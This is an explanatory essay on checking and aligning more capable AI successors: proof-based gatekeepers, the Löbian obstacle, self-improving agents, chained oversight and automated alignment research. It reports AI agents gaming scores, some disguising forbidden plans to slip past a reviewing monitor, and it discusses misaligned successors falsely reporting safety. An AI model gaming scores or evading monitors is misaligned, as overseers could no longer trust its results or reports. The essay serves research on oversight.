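Pérez-Acle also ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes from programs built to defeat the gatekeeper, not from typical ones. This finding is less reassuring when a successor might want to deceive its checker. But if the gatekeeper requires a proof, a deceptive program without one does not run. The theorem therefore limits how many useful systems people can approve more than it threatens the safety of approved systems.

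A simple verifier is also limited in what it can certify about complex systems. Pérez-Acle shows that any correct set of rules *n* bits long fails to certify some compliant program of about *n* bits. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for any sound verification system, and finds that more computing power does not remove the limit. A weaker AI with fixed axioms therefore cannot certify every safe successor, but it may be able to certify one that developers designed with this limit in mind.

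### Machine-written proofs in 2026

Automated proof has advanced quickly. Tegmark and Omohundro report that AI could prove 56.5% of the theorems in the Metamath collection in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022. By 2025, AI was writing machine-checked proofs of problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the current plan of a British government programme, lists this work and a system that breaks hard proofs into smaller goals.

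Proofs about software have a longer practical record, but people did most of the early work. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took what Tegmark and Omohundro call "gargantuan effort". In a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, systems with verified components, including a helicopter with a crew, withstood sustained attacks from expert hackers. Such proofs have historically scaled poorly to larger systems. AI could change this, but it also adds to the amount of code that needs checking. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific toolkit, a task estimated to take a person 2 to 17 weeks.

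Proofs also suit the way companies train AI, because a checker can score them quickly and accurately. David Dalrymple, who founded the British programme, points out in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that an AI can pass a set of tests by handling only the cases they include, while a proof has to cover every case. Cheating would be much harder for a model that has to produce a proof, though it could still exploit a mistake in the specification.

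Dickson conceded in 2024 that AI would probably get better at finding proofs, but doubted that it would help much with world models and specifications before superintelligence arrived. Most of the progress since then has been in finding proofs. Making proofs easier to find is still valuable, because it lets people try many designs and specifications that used to take too much work to verify. But it doesn't correct a wrong specification, and a proof based on one guarantees the wrong thing.

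### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest project described here to test these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, set out in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), was to build a gatekeeper for powerful AI. One set of AI systems would help experts write a world model and specification, another would search for proofs, and a third would train controllers that were easier to verify. ARIA hoped to demonstrate the method on a task such as managing electricity grids and to persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

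In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI, because general models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities. It moved the £18 million set aside for that work to verification tools. It later dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple now advises the programme.

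ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, according to the web page for its *Safeguarded AI* programme. They include software for containing AI agents and protection for code on millions of Android devices. ARIA aims to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes projects organised in eight-week sprints so that teams can raise their ambitions as AI improves.

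ARIA's change of direction supports both sides of the debate. Supporters were right that general AI would soon take over much of the work of finding proofs. But the programme has become less ambitious about controlling AI itself. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely, so the programme focuses on making society more resilient. Verified software would make it harder for a hostile AI to break into a power station, but would not prove that the AI was safe.

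The timetable is also tight. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and in their November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. Proofs could help before then by securing the computers on which companies train and contain their models, which is close to the first step of Omohundro's strategy. A proof covering how a large language model behaves in the open world is much less likely by then.

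Untrusted AI can write the proofs, but it may also help write the specifications, and a checker can't catch a subtle mistake or a deliberate omission in a specification. Under Ammann's plan, people would focus on the specifications and assumptions, while AI points out unusual cases and hidden premises. Ammann acknowledges that how much this helps people still depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI is.

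## Why a system cannot simply prove its successor's reasoning sound

A proof checker examines one finished proof at a time, so its verdict does not depend on who wrote the proof. An AI deciding whether to build its own successor has a harder problem because it must judge the successor's reasoning before anyone has seen the decisions that reasoning will produce. If the AI acts only on proofs, a theorem of mathematical logic limits what it can prove about the successor's reasoning.

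Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They studied agents that would approve building very similar agents with similar goals, which could then approve others in turn. They called these agents "tiling" because the pattern repeats like tiles across a floor. If a safety property tiles, it lasts from one generation to the next without anyone having to restore it.

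### Judging a successor without predicting it

Suppose an AI chooses the control programs for a city's water heaters. It has a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, called T, which includes arithmetic and a model of how water warms. It installs a program only after finding a proof in T that the program never lets the water exceed 80°C. The AI is considering a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs a thousand times faster.

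The AI cannot list the programs that its successor will install. If it could find them all itself, it would have little use for a successor. The designers of the chess computer Deep Blue similarly could not predict its moves. The Alignment Forum's entry on *Vingean reflection* explains that they looked at how the program searched through possible games and concluded that it was trying to win. Vingean reflection, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is this kind of reasoning about an agent whose exact actions one cannot predict.

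For the water heaters, the general argument would be:

1. The successor installs a program only if it has found a proof in T that the program is safe.
2. If T proves that a program is safe, then the program is safe.
3. So every program that the successor installs is safe.

The AI can establish the first step by reading the successor's code, and the third follows from the other two. Because the AI acts only on proofs, it must also prove the second step within T, the only theory it has, even though it already relies on T for everything it does.

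### Löb's theorem

Suppose a program leaves the heater on permanently, and T proves that this is unsafe. For this program, the second step amounts to the claim that T does not also prove it safe. A theory that contains a contradiction proves every statement, so if there is even one statement T does not prove, T must be consistent, meaning free of contradictions. If the AI proved the second step in T, it would therefore also prove in T that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931), no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

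Löb's theorem, from 1955, extends the result to every statement. It concerns claims of the form "if T proves S, then S is true". Each of these says only that one particular proof would be reliable, so one might expect T to prove them all. But Löb showed that T can prove such a claim only if it can already prove S itself. If □S stands for "T proves S", the theorem is:

if T proves □S → S, then T proves S

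The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, which means "if T proves L, then S". Gödel had shown how to construct such sentences.

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves that it proves L, because it only has to check a finished proof. These two facts together give S. So if T proves L, T proves S.
2. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves S".
3. Now assume that T proves "if T proves S, then S". Combined with step 2, this means that T proves "if T proves L, then S".
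4. That statement is L. So T proves L, and by step 1 it proves S.

Therefore, unless the AI can already prove a program safe, it cannot prove that a safety proof for that program would be reliable. It would have to do the successor's work before it could approve the successor. The same argument would prevent the AI from approving an exact copy of itself, so the obstacle does not depend on the successor's speed. It also does not suggest that the successor is dangerous, since every program the successor installed might be safe even though the AI could not prove this in advance.

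The same problem appears outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) examines the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. These logics assume that agents know what follows from what they know, and know that they know it. They also assume that whatever an agent knows is true, or at least that its beliefs never contradict each other. If the agent can form self-referential sentences, these assumptions lead to a contradiction. The paper offers two alternative logics that avoid it.

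### A tower of theories

People who use T usually believe that it is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. They could give the AI this belief as an extra axiom. Call the original theory T₀, and the theory with this axiom added T₁. An AI that uses T₁ can complete the argument about the heaters, as long as its successor uses T₀. People can repeat the step by adding the assumption that T₁ is sound to get T₂, and so on.

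The drawback is that each generation has to use a weaker theory than the one before. An AI that starts with T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. The tenth successor uses T₀ and cannot approve another. Later AIs may think faster, but they accept fewer proofs, even though the process is supposed to produce better reasoners. For example, an AI that uses T₀ has no proof that T₀ is consistent, although its predecessor could prove this in T₁.

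Adding more levels only postpones the end of the chain. An AI that started above all the finite levels would still have to choose a finite level for its successor, perhaps the millionth, which would leave a million generations. A single theory that assumed its own soundness would avoid this descent, but by Löb's theorem it would prove every statement, including the claim that a permanently heated tank is safe.

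According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to their work, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways around the descent. Each constructs an endless chain of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of proving power.

Parametric polymorphism is one approach to an endless chain of successors. The agents' proofs contain a symbol, κ, that stands for an unspecified whole number. An agent proves that its plan is safe for κ more steps. By the time its successor takes over, one step has passed, so the agent has to rely on the successor for only κ − 1 steps. The same argument works for any κ, so the successor can use it again with the same theory. But the agent can show only that things will go well for some finite number of steps that it cannot name, not for all future time.

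An endless chain of successors can also fail through the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, at any time. If it can prove that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, it can leave the job to the successor. If every successor reasons the same way, nobody ever presses the button. A theory that lets agents trust their successors too easily can therefore be as harmful as one that never lets them trust their successors.

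*Paradoxes of rational agency* proposes the simpler restriction of letting the second agent think but not act. In the heater example, the faster AI would search for programs and proofs, and the original AI would check each proof and install the program. The original AI would never have to trust the other's reasoning in general. For an AI that rewrites itself, this could mean keeping some of its code fixed. The restriction seems acceptable for heaters, but it is a serious limitation if the successor has to act faster than the original can check, or if the fixed code is what most needs improving.

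### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent could also give up on certainty. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning (cited in Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, *Understanding Trust*, 2025). A probabilistic agent can expect about 99% of the things it considers 99% likely to turn out to be true, without having to claim that everything it believes is true.

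Such an agent can still run into contradictions when it reasons about its own probabilities. One example is the sentence "this agent gives this sentence a probability below 50%". If the agent knew it had given the sentence 40%, it would know the sentence was true and should give it 100%. If it knew it had given 60%, it would know the sentence was false and should give it 0%.

In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a solution called probabilistic reflection. The agent gives a probability of exactly 50% to the sentence "The agent gives this sentence a probability below 50%." But it knows its own probabilities only to within a margin of error, which can be as small as one likes but never zero, so it cannot tell whether its probability is 50% or very slightly less. The agent stays consistent by giving up exact knowledge of its own probabilities. The full scheme requires far more computation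 than any real machine could do.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction, a method that a computer could in principle use to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. For example, someone who has not calculated the trillionth digit of π might reasonably give each possible digit a 10% chance.

Logical induction requires that an agent's probabilities not be easy to exploit, taking into account how much computation a winning betting strategy would need. The usual test of rational probabilities is stricter, and requires that no bookmaker can offer a set of bets that is certain to take the agent's money. An agent still uncertain about digits of π would fail that test, because a bookmaker who had calculated more of them would win easily. As a logical inductor thinks for longer, it becomes confident that its axioms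 will not produce a contradiction within any particular computable number of steps. This gives it much of the practical benefit of trusting its own theory, although it does not prove the theory consistent.

These guarantees, however, concern the long run. Demski and colleagues note that the agent's early beliefs "can be almost anything", because it has not had time to make them coherent. An agent choosing a successor this year could not tell from the theory whether it had thought for long enough. Logical induction also describes how to form beliefs, not how to make decisions, and Demski and colleagues found that the decision theory they wanted to use does not fit it well.

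### The Gödel machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, the best-known design for an AI that improves itself by proof. It can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility, a measure of how well it is likely to achieve its goals. If its axioms are true, it never makes a change that lowers its expected utility.

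*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that requiring proof of improvement can rule out real improvements. In the paper's simplest model, a program scores 1 if it eventually stops with the right answer and 0 otherwise. To prove that a new program is an improvement, a prover has to show that the old one never gives the right answer, even if it runs forever. A computer could list every provable improvement by working through all possible proofs, but no procedure can list every real improvement, because it would also have to recognise every program that never gives the right answer. Infinitely many real improvements must therefore have no proof, since a procedure could add any finite number of missing entries to its list.

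Although the machine misses infinitely many improvements, it might still find plenty of others. The bigger difficulty in practice is that useful changes to AI can rarely be proved useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool might help or confuse the agent, depending on the task and how the agent's language model was trained. No set of axioms describes a language model well enough to prove which will happen.

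Their Darwin Gödel Machine therefore replaces proof with testing. It starts with a single coding agent, made of a language model and the software that lets it read, write and run code. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks an agent from its archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a new feature.
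3. The agent adds this feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks, and keeps it if it runs and can still edit code.

An agent can stay in the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, because a later agent may build something useful on it. After 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system did worse when Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes, or when each agent could build only on the latest version.

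This is good evidence that an AI can improve its own tools without proving anything, but the agents in the experiment never retrained the language model and could not change the rules for choosing and testing new agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that later systems, including one called Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

Zhang and colleagues also assumed that an agent that is better at coding tasks is better at improving itself. This is plausible, since improving its own code is a coding task. However, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent with a lower coding score can lead to better descendants than one with a higher score. One of the paper's co-authors is Schmidhuber, who invented the proof-based machine and now also works on versions that rely on tests.

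Testing can also approve a series of changes that each make the system worse. Moser and colleagues show this with a benchmark that has a time limit. In a small version of their example, an AI starts out able to do six tasks, all too slowly to count. Each new version does one more task quickly but loses the ability to do another:

| Version | Tasks done in time | Tasks done too slowly to count | Benchmark score | Tasks it can really do |
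|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Second | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Fourth | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The benchmark score rises every time, while the number of tasks the AI can do falls by half. This can happen without any version deceiving anyone. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss here, but only works if the testers have some idea of what the usual test misses. A Gödel machine with the right goal and true axioms would have rejected all three changes, so giving up proof removes a real safeguard even though it makes progress possible.

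### How far the obstacle reaches

The Löbian obstacle applies to an agent that must prove that its successor's proofs are reliable. It does not stop an outside checker from confirming a fixed property of a fixed program. In the heater example, an engineer can check a proof about any control program the successor proposes. The engineer has to trust T, as people trust ordinary arithmetic, but does not have to prove in T that T is sound.

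Some safety properties can also pass from one generation to the next without any claim about the successor's reasoning. Suppose an AI can send payments only through a verified gate that enforces a list of approved accounts, and it cannot install a new version of itself that lacks the gate. The AI could prove that every later version will pay only approved accounts, because the proof does not depend on those versions reasoning correctly. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* argues for a more general form of this approach, in which a system must supply a proof with every change it makes to itself, so that people can prove properties of the whole system even as it changes. Like other formal verification, this covers only properties that people can specify.

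Current AI systems do not rely on proofs to decide what to do, although a language model can write a proof about a program. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raised this objection, noting that AI had recently succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. It added that an agent's proofs about the world depend on the probabilities it assumes at the start, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations. The first point has held up very well. The second holds for proofs about the physical world, but not for proofs about what a piece of code does.

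One reader of Demski's post *Seeking Collaborators* doubted that the obstacle matters much for AI that improves itself within limits. If the learning algorithm stays fixed, the AI it produces could become very powerful without having to approve a new way of reasoning. The Darwin Gödel Machine works this way, and AI development in general may too, for as long as people decide how to train each new model. The obstacle would matter more for an AI that redesigned its own methods of reasoning all the way to superintelligence.

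In these examples, people and fixed rules decide whose reasoning to trust, because the agent could not decide this for itself. If AI takes over that job, the same problem returns, even for systems that don't use formal logic. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the Löbian obstacle to language models that improve themselves, and aims only for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. It argues that such a model cannot predict how a change will affect its future reasoning unless it has an accurate picture of how it processes information, makes mistakes and responds to changes in itself.

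### Demski's work on trust

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) treat the tiling problem as one case of the broader question of how an agent can delegate to another that may become much more intelligent. A person who builds an AI faces this question, and so does an AI that expects to learn and change for many years. Delegation can go wrong even if the successor is not malicious, because the first agent may not fully understand its own goals and so may be unable to tell the successor what to aim for.

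*Understanding Trust* makes the question precise by defining trust between agents. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A property tiles if earlier versions of an agent trust later versions to keep it. Demski and colleagues study agents that choose whatever they expect to work out best. These agents do not need proofs, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle for them. They follow updateless decision theory, which means they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in.

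The simplest result assumes that an agent's success depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks. Under this assumption, an agent that plans all its future actions at once never gains by modifying itself, because it could plan to take the same actions without the modification. Demski and colleagues call this result unsatisfying because an agent that has already planned everything never has to trust a later version of itself with a new decision.

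An agent that makes its decisions one at a time is more realistic, but it may fail to cooperate with itself. In one example, an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If the agent thinks that its other choice will be green with probability *q*, green is worth $10*q* and red is worth $5(1 − *q*). When *q* is below a third, it presses red, although pressing green both times would pay twice as much as pressing red both times, so it would have a good reason to modify itself.

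Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an agent deciding one step at a time also has no reason to modify itself. The agent must be free of coordination problems like this one, and each modification can change only one later decision. The agent must also know how good its later choice will be, though not what it will choose. They compare this to knowing how strong your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. This requirement is almost as demanding as predicting the successor, which Vingean reflection was supposed to make unnecessary. A later manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, instead requires that the agent's errors shrink towards zero on average as it learns.

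Demski and colleagues acknowledge that these results are still a long way from practical advice. The results also show only that an agent would preserve its way of making decisions, and an agent with harmful goals could preserve those just as reliably. For safety, people need to know whether they would have reason to wish they had built the AI differently. Demski's current research, described on the *Abram Demski* page of MATS, a training programme in AI safety, approaches this question with two logical inductors, one representing human progress in science and philosophy and the other representing the progress of AI. The aim is to find out when one should trust the other. Demski has begun with the simpler case of an agent that has only to trust itself, and considers even that difficult.

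## Supervising a stronger successor without proof

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will behave well in the open world, so AI companies have to supervise their systems in other ways. In a leading proposal, people first align one system, meaning they train it to pursue the aims they intend and check that it does. That system then helps them align a more capable successor, which helps them align the next, and so on, up to systems that people could not have supervised by themselves.

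### The arithmetic of a chain

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes how each generation of AI would help align and check the next. Copies of the current system, Agent N, work with human researchers to look for ways to align Agent N+1. Their work ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (secretly pursuing an aim of its own). If the estimate is high enough, the company puts Agent N+1 to work, including on the assessment of Agent N+2. The hope is that each system will be only a little more capable than the last, so that the current system can always align the next.

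If each link keeps the intended aims with probability 0.98, independently of the others, a chain of *n* links holds with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% for ten links and 49% for 35. For the 35-link chain to hold with 99% probability, each link would need a probability of about 0.9997.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same decay as a half-life, the time until the chance of having kept control falls to one half. If the chance of keeping control is 0.98 at each link, that takes about 34 generations. The half-life is then about 17 years if a new generation arrives every six months, and less than three years if one arrives every month.

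Later links would probably be weaker, because later systems are harder to check. If the first link has a 98% chance of holding and each later link's chance is one percentage point lower than the previous link's, the chance that all ten hold is 51%, compared with 82% if every link had a 98% chance.

### Why the links are not independent

If the links were independent, a failure at the fifth generation would have no effect on the sixth. The 35th system would have a 98% chance of having the intended aims, whatever had happened before it. The 49% would only be the chance that no generation had failed.

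In a real chain, the fifth system helps train and assess the sixth. If the fifth is misaligned, it can pass on its own aims and report that everything is fine, and the sixth can do the same for the seventh. One failure can corrupt every later generation, so the chance that the 35th system has the intended aims also falls to 49%.

Links can also share a cause of failure. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a company's method is flawed from the start, and that otherwise it works every time. The chain then holds with probability 98% however long it is, which is much better than 49%. But a flaw might matter only once the AIs pass some level of ability. The method would then succeed at every early link and fail at every later one, and people would have trusted it wrongly because of its early success.

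Shared causes of failure matter most when people combine several checks of the same system. Suppose five tests each have a 10% chance of missing a misaligned successor. If the tests are independent, all five miss it once in 100,000 cases. But if half of each test's misses come from a blind spot that all five share, they all miss it about 5% of the time, which is 5,000 times as often.

Bowkis and colleagues think this is a serious risk when AI does the research. Copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes, their human reviewers share biases, and many studies rest on the same assumptions. Ten papers might each give sound evidence that Agent N+1 is safe, but all depend on one theory of how such models work. Someone who counted them as ten independent pieces of evidence would be far too confident, even if no paper contained an error.

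### Many small steps or a few large ones

A company can bridge the same gap in ability with many small steps or a few large ones. Small steps are easier to supervise, but there are more of them to get wrong. Engels and colleagues studied this trade-off, which they call nested scalable oversight, by having language models play games against each other. One model, the Guard, acted as overseer, and another, the Houdini, tried to get past it. They rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. If the Guard's score is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability

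1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Equal players each win half the time, and a player who is 400 points ahead wins 91% of the time.

Suppose people want to reach a system 800 points more capable than their first trusted overseer, and that an extra point of general ability is worth one point to either player. The game may also favour the overseer by *b* points when the two are equally capable. If people divide the 800 points into *n* equal steps, the chance that every step succeeds is

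(1 / (1 + 10^((800/*n* − *b*)/400)))ⁿ

| Number of steps | Overseer favoured by 800 points | Overseer favoured by 400 points | Even game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 83% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 88% | 33% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 85% | 23% | Under 0.1% |
| 20 | 78% | 9% | Under 0.1% |

More steps help at first, because each overseer faces an opponent closer to its own level. They stop helping because every step adds a chance of failure, however small the step is. An overseer favoured by 400 points still loses to an equally capable opponent one time in 11. If the game favours neither side, dividing the gap into more steps only raises the chance of failure. Finding forms of supervision that strongly favour the overseer therefore matters most, and choosing the number of steps comes second.

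Engels and colleagues fitted scores to four games and calculated the chance of success with the best number of steps, for a target 400 points above the first overseer in general ability:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters has the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group, by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
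| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate appears to be by far the best, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. More encouragingly, better judges did better in Debate while better debaters gained almost nothing, so oversight improved as models did. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, so oversight got worse as models improved. Stronger attackers were more likely to write a flaw that worked, but they did not hide their flaws any better.

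These percentages are not forecasts for real AI systems. The models were playing roles assigned by their prompts, and the strongest ones were much weaker than today's. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and multiplied the results, and they warn that errors in a real chain could build on each other.

### Weak-to-strong training

Besides using the games to test whether a weak overseer can catch a strong system, researchers have studied whether a weak supervisor can train one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model to stand in for people and a large model to stand in for an AI more capable than people. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels, including the wrong ones.

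The large model can end up better than its teacher. It may already know how to do the task from its earlier training, and need the labels only to show which task its trainers want. If it learns the labels too thoroughly, however, it copies the teacher's mistakes as well. The standard measure of success is the performance gap recovered, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives as

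(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score the large model reaches when researchers train it on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 74% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 14 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, a fraction of 0.7. The fraction is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if it reaches the ceiling.

The size of the step also matters. On a set of image-recognition tests, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that students recovered much of the gap when the teacher was nearly as good as the ceiling, and steadily less as the teacher got weaker. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory, that the student's errors depend mainly on the teacher's quality and on what the training rewards. It also finds that training too long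 on a weak teacher's labels increases those errors.

In all this work, the researchers knew the correct answers, so they could calculate the ceiling and see how much the student had missed. Nobody would have those answers when supervising an AI that is better than every person at the task.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic reported an attempt to have AI do this research itself. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. Each copy started from a different broad idea, ran its own experiments and shared its findings with the others. The strong model's main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

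Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. Without assigned starting points, the nine agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and did worse.

The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems that the agents had not used to develop it. A second method worked in mathematics but failed in coding. Wen and colleagues then tried another leading method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. This method had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the laboratory, but it improved Sonnet 4's score by half a point, which was too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied it badly, but also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to find them.

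The agents also cheated. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some changed one answer at a time to learn from the score which answers were correct. On the mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it could do well without the weak teacher. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. A score of 0.97 is therefore good evidence that AI can search quickly for ways to raise a score, but weaker evidence that it has solved the problem of supervising a stronger model.

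### Ten measurable failures

Anthropic's follow-up in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, studied problems closer to those companies have with real products. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, flattering users and giving in to "jailbreaks" (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to two days proposing training methods for a small open model, trying them and building on each other's results.

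The agents' score combined three to five tests, and a method scored zero if it failed to improve on even one of them. The researchers rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For each failure, they also hid one safety test from the agents, and they forbade the agents to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

The best methods closed between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. Reward hacking is when a model exploits a flaw in its goal instead of doing what the user wants. Scores on the hidden tests also improved for all ten failures, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

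The agents did better than 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the average human idea closed 20%. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it uses the best of more than a hundred attempts by the agents but the average of six human ideas. Claude's best method was only about 20% better than the best human one. The safety researchers also could not test and improve their ideas, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest.

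In the experiment closest to a real case of one AI generation aligning the next, Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

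This is promising, but the step in capability was very small. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Opus 4.8 scores 158. The early version had also already received some training on aligned behaviour. The comparison covers only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was working on, while Anthropic's own training has many other aims.

Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method in case it scored higher by luck, but some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewing model. The monitor relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, which later models may not do.

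### What the scores leave untested

A test can measure only failures that someone has thought of. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no test because they are too new or too mild in today's models, and that these could still become dangerous in a successor. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, whereas each of their methods took about half an hour to train. They also did not check whether the improvements survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks.

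Rare failures are hard to catch even when people know what to look for. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of finding nothing. If 100 million users each had one conversation with the model, the failure would happen about 100 times.

Someone also has to decide what the scores mean. Bowkis and colleagues call this a fuzzy task, meaning one without clear criteria for a right answer, and human judgement on it is often systematically wrong. Researchers can't give a powerful AI the chance to cause a disaster and see whether it does, so they test it in safer situations and judge how far the results carry over. Physicists believed for decades that an invisible medium carried light, until experiments and a better theory corrected them, but a company that wrongly trusts a powerful AI may not have that long to find its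 mistake.

AI could make such errors harder to find. Developers train models on human approval, so the mistakes that remain are likely to be the ones people fail to notice. Some will be mistakes a human researcher would be unlikely to make, such as naming a file in a way that lets the model recognize it is being tested. AI can also produce more studies than anyone can read carefully, and may come to rely on arguments that no person can follow.

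More capable models are also harder to supervise because their work is more complex and a misaligned model would have more strategies to choose from. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

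Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train AI for judgements that people cannot check. One is to train it on similar tasks with known answers and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, an AI might learn to predict the results of past honesty tests and then design a better one. But if the past tests measured honesty badly, the AI would learn their flaws, and nobody could confirm that its new test was better.

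The other is scalable oversight, which includes methods such as debate that break a hard question into parts a person can judge. Some parts will still be hard to judge. People would also have to combine the answers, and existing methods have no good way to do this when the answers are probabilities that depend on each other. Researchers can at least practise on questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't, and see which methods bring the non-experts' answers closer to the experts'.

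### Safety cases

A company can turn all this evidence into a decision by making a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument might be that the model is unable to cause a disaster, that monitoring would stop it if it tried, or that it would not try. The first claim is the easiest to test, but it stops being true as models improve, and the company then has to rely on the other two.

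Some people want safety cases to control the pace of AI development. A company would have to convince outside auditors that a model was safe before deploying it. If it couldn't, it would have to stop development until it had dealt with the auditors' concerns. The appeal is that development would slow down only when there was a reason.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgement while under great pressure to let development continue, so companies might carry on as before with official approval. The rule might also take effect too late. Thieves could steal a dangerous discovery from a company that had not deployed anything, and a company told to stop at the last moment might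 not be able to.

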